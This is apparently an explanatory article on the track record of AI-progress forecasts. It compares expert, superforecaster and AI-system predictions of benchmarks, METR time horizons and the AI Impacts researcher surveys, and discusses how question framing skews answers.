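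The result reflects less badly on AI forecasters than it seems to, because it covers all 38 questions, and many of those were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, and in 2022 there was hardly any trend to extend towards an Olympiad gold.

When a trend exists, forecasters sometimes discount it too heavily. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

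The table shows what the panel would have got by extending METR's trend from the survey's first day.

| | End of 2026 | Date of an 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |

For 2026, the panel's answers match the slower of the two rates, although METR had suggested the faster one more than a year earlier. The experts expected the 8-hour horizon more than two years later than either trend implied. They may turn out to be right if progress slows, but it would have to slow soon, because Mythos Preview's horizon was less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours.

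Cotra forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index by extending its trend. The best score in January was 154, and the index had been rising 15.5 points a year, so her median for December was 169. Trends are less useful when growth speeds up. AI companies' revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025, after many forecasters had assumed it would keep growing two- or threefold.

### Who did well

| Forecasters | Forecast made | Range | What happened |
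|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts and superforecasters | 2022 | Up to 3 years | AI benchmarks rose much faster |
| AI Digest participants | Around the end of 2024 | 1 year | Benchmarks close overall, revenue much higher |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 8 months | Progress about two-thirds as fast |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | 1 year | One small programming test rose faster |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 1 year | Faster, by her own estimate |
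| LEAP experts and superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 8 months | Time horizon nearly there within weeks |

Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected rapid progress were about right or too fast, while the forecasts for 2026 were mostly too slow. Cotra likewise overestimated nearly every benchmark for 2025, then underestimated progress in 2026. Part of the difference between these groups of forecasters may therefore come from the year they were predicting, and six sets of overlapping forecasts are too few to separate the effect of the year from that of the group.

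Knowing the subject helps up to a point. In the 2022 tournament, a comparison group of educated laypeople did far worse than experts or superforecasters. Among people who already follow AI closely, general outlook seems to matter less. AI Digest participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who tend to expect human-level AI early, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though their worst results came from predicting too much progress.

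A good forecasting record over one year does not show who is right about 2040. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about how much they matter. The tournament's most accurate forecasters also did not share a particular view about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

A median also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

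### What the question asks

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The system doesn't have to be built, so outsiders can't observe the exact date a task becomes feasible.

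Some answers can still be checked roughly. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to fine-tune a language model (train an existing one further) by itself. AI could probably do this by the end of 2025, when a model exceeded the human standard on RE-Bench, whose problems include fine-tuning GPT-2. The researchers also listed proving publishable mathematical theorems as one of the few tasks that AI was more than ten years from doing. AI was already proving new theorems by the summer of 2026, though it may not yet meet the survey's full description of the task.

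Researchers have not always been too pessimistic about individual tasks. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates for 15 in the newer surveys.

The form of a question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. It asked the other half how likely this was to happen by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years.

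The latest survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, still has a wide gap between the forecasts for that milestone (2042) and for the automation of every occupation (2098). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that about 10% of the invited researchers replied and that staff of frontier laboratories were probably underrepresented.

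Changes in a forecast over time are more informative than any single date, if the question stays the same. The forecast date for AI to outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If readers can predict that the next survey will give an earlier date, the current date is probably too late, but three revisions, one of them by only a year, are weak evidence for that prediction.

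LEAP asks its panel when most of them will agree that human-level AI exists, which avoids a dispute over how to define it. This makes the question possible to settle, but it also means that panelists are predicting one another's opinions. The median expert forecast is 2050, assuming the panel reaches agreement before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader showed that it had misdescribed a question of this type, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

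### AI systems as forecasters

If an AI system could forecast AI progress better than people can, everyone would have more notice of new capabilities. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI.

The models were good at recognising how a problem would be solved, with GPT-5.4 picking the right method from four options 79% of the time. But they were poor at judging whether an advance would happen at all. Each question described either a real advance or an altered version that hadn't occurred, and GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no".

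The models also dated the advances too late, by a median of 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues treat this as a bias in the models, but some of the error comes from including only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that each of 100 possible advances is equally likely to come at any time over the next five years. A test held after one year would include only the advances that had already happened, so the forecaster would seem to have dated them all too late.

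The models' predicted dates were most accurate for AI advances. Wu and colleagues scored each date as e^(−0.1|Δt|), where Δt is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and an error of seven months scores about 0.5. The models averaged 0.48 on AI and 0.20 on chemistry. But they all missed one AI advance that looked easy to predict. They were told that the record on a version of OSWorld was 79.6% in April 2026, and every model predicted that a score of 83% would come after May, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in May.

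People were right 73% of the time about whether each of 100 AI advances would happen, while GPT-4o, given the same background material, was right 52.5% of the time. But GPT-4o was an old model by then. The participants also answered after many of the events had taken place. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the result.

Newer systems look much stronger on general forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and from data such as economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems search for current information and often combine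 several models, while Wu and colleagues mainly tested single models without search.

The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026. ForecastBench's questions are also not specific to AI, and superforecasters are a weak standard of comparison for AI forecasts, judging by the 2022 tournament.
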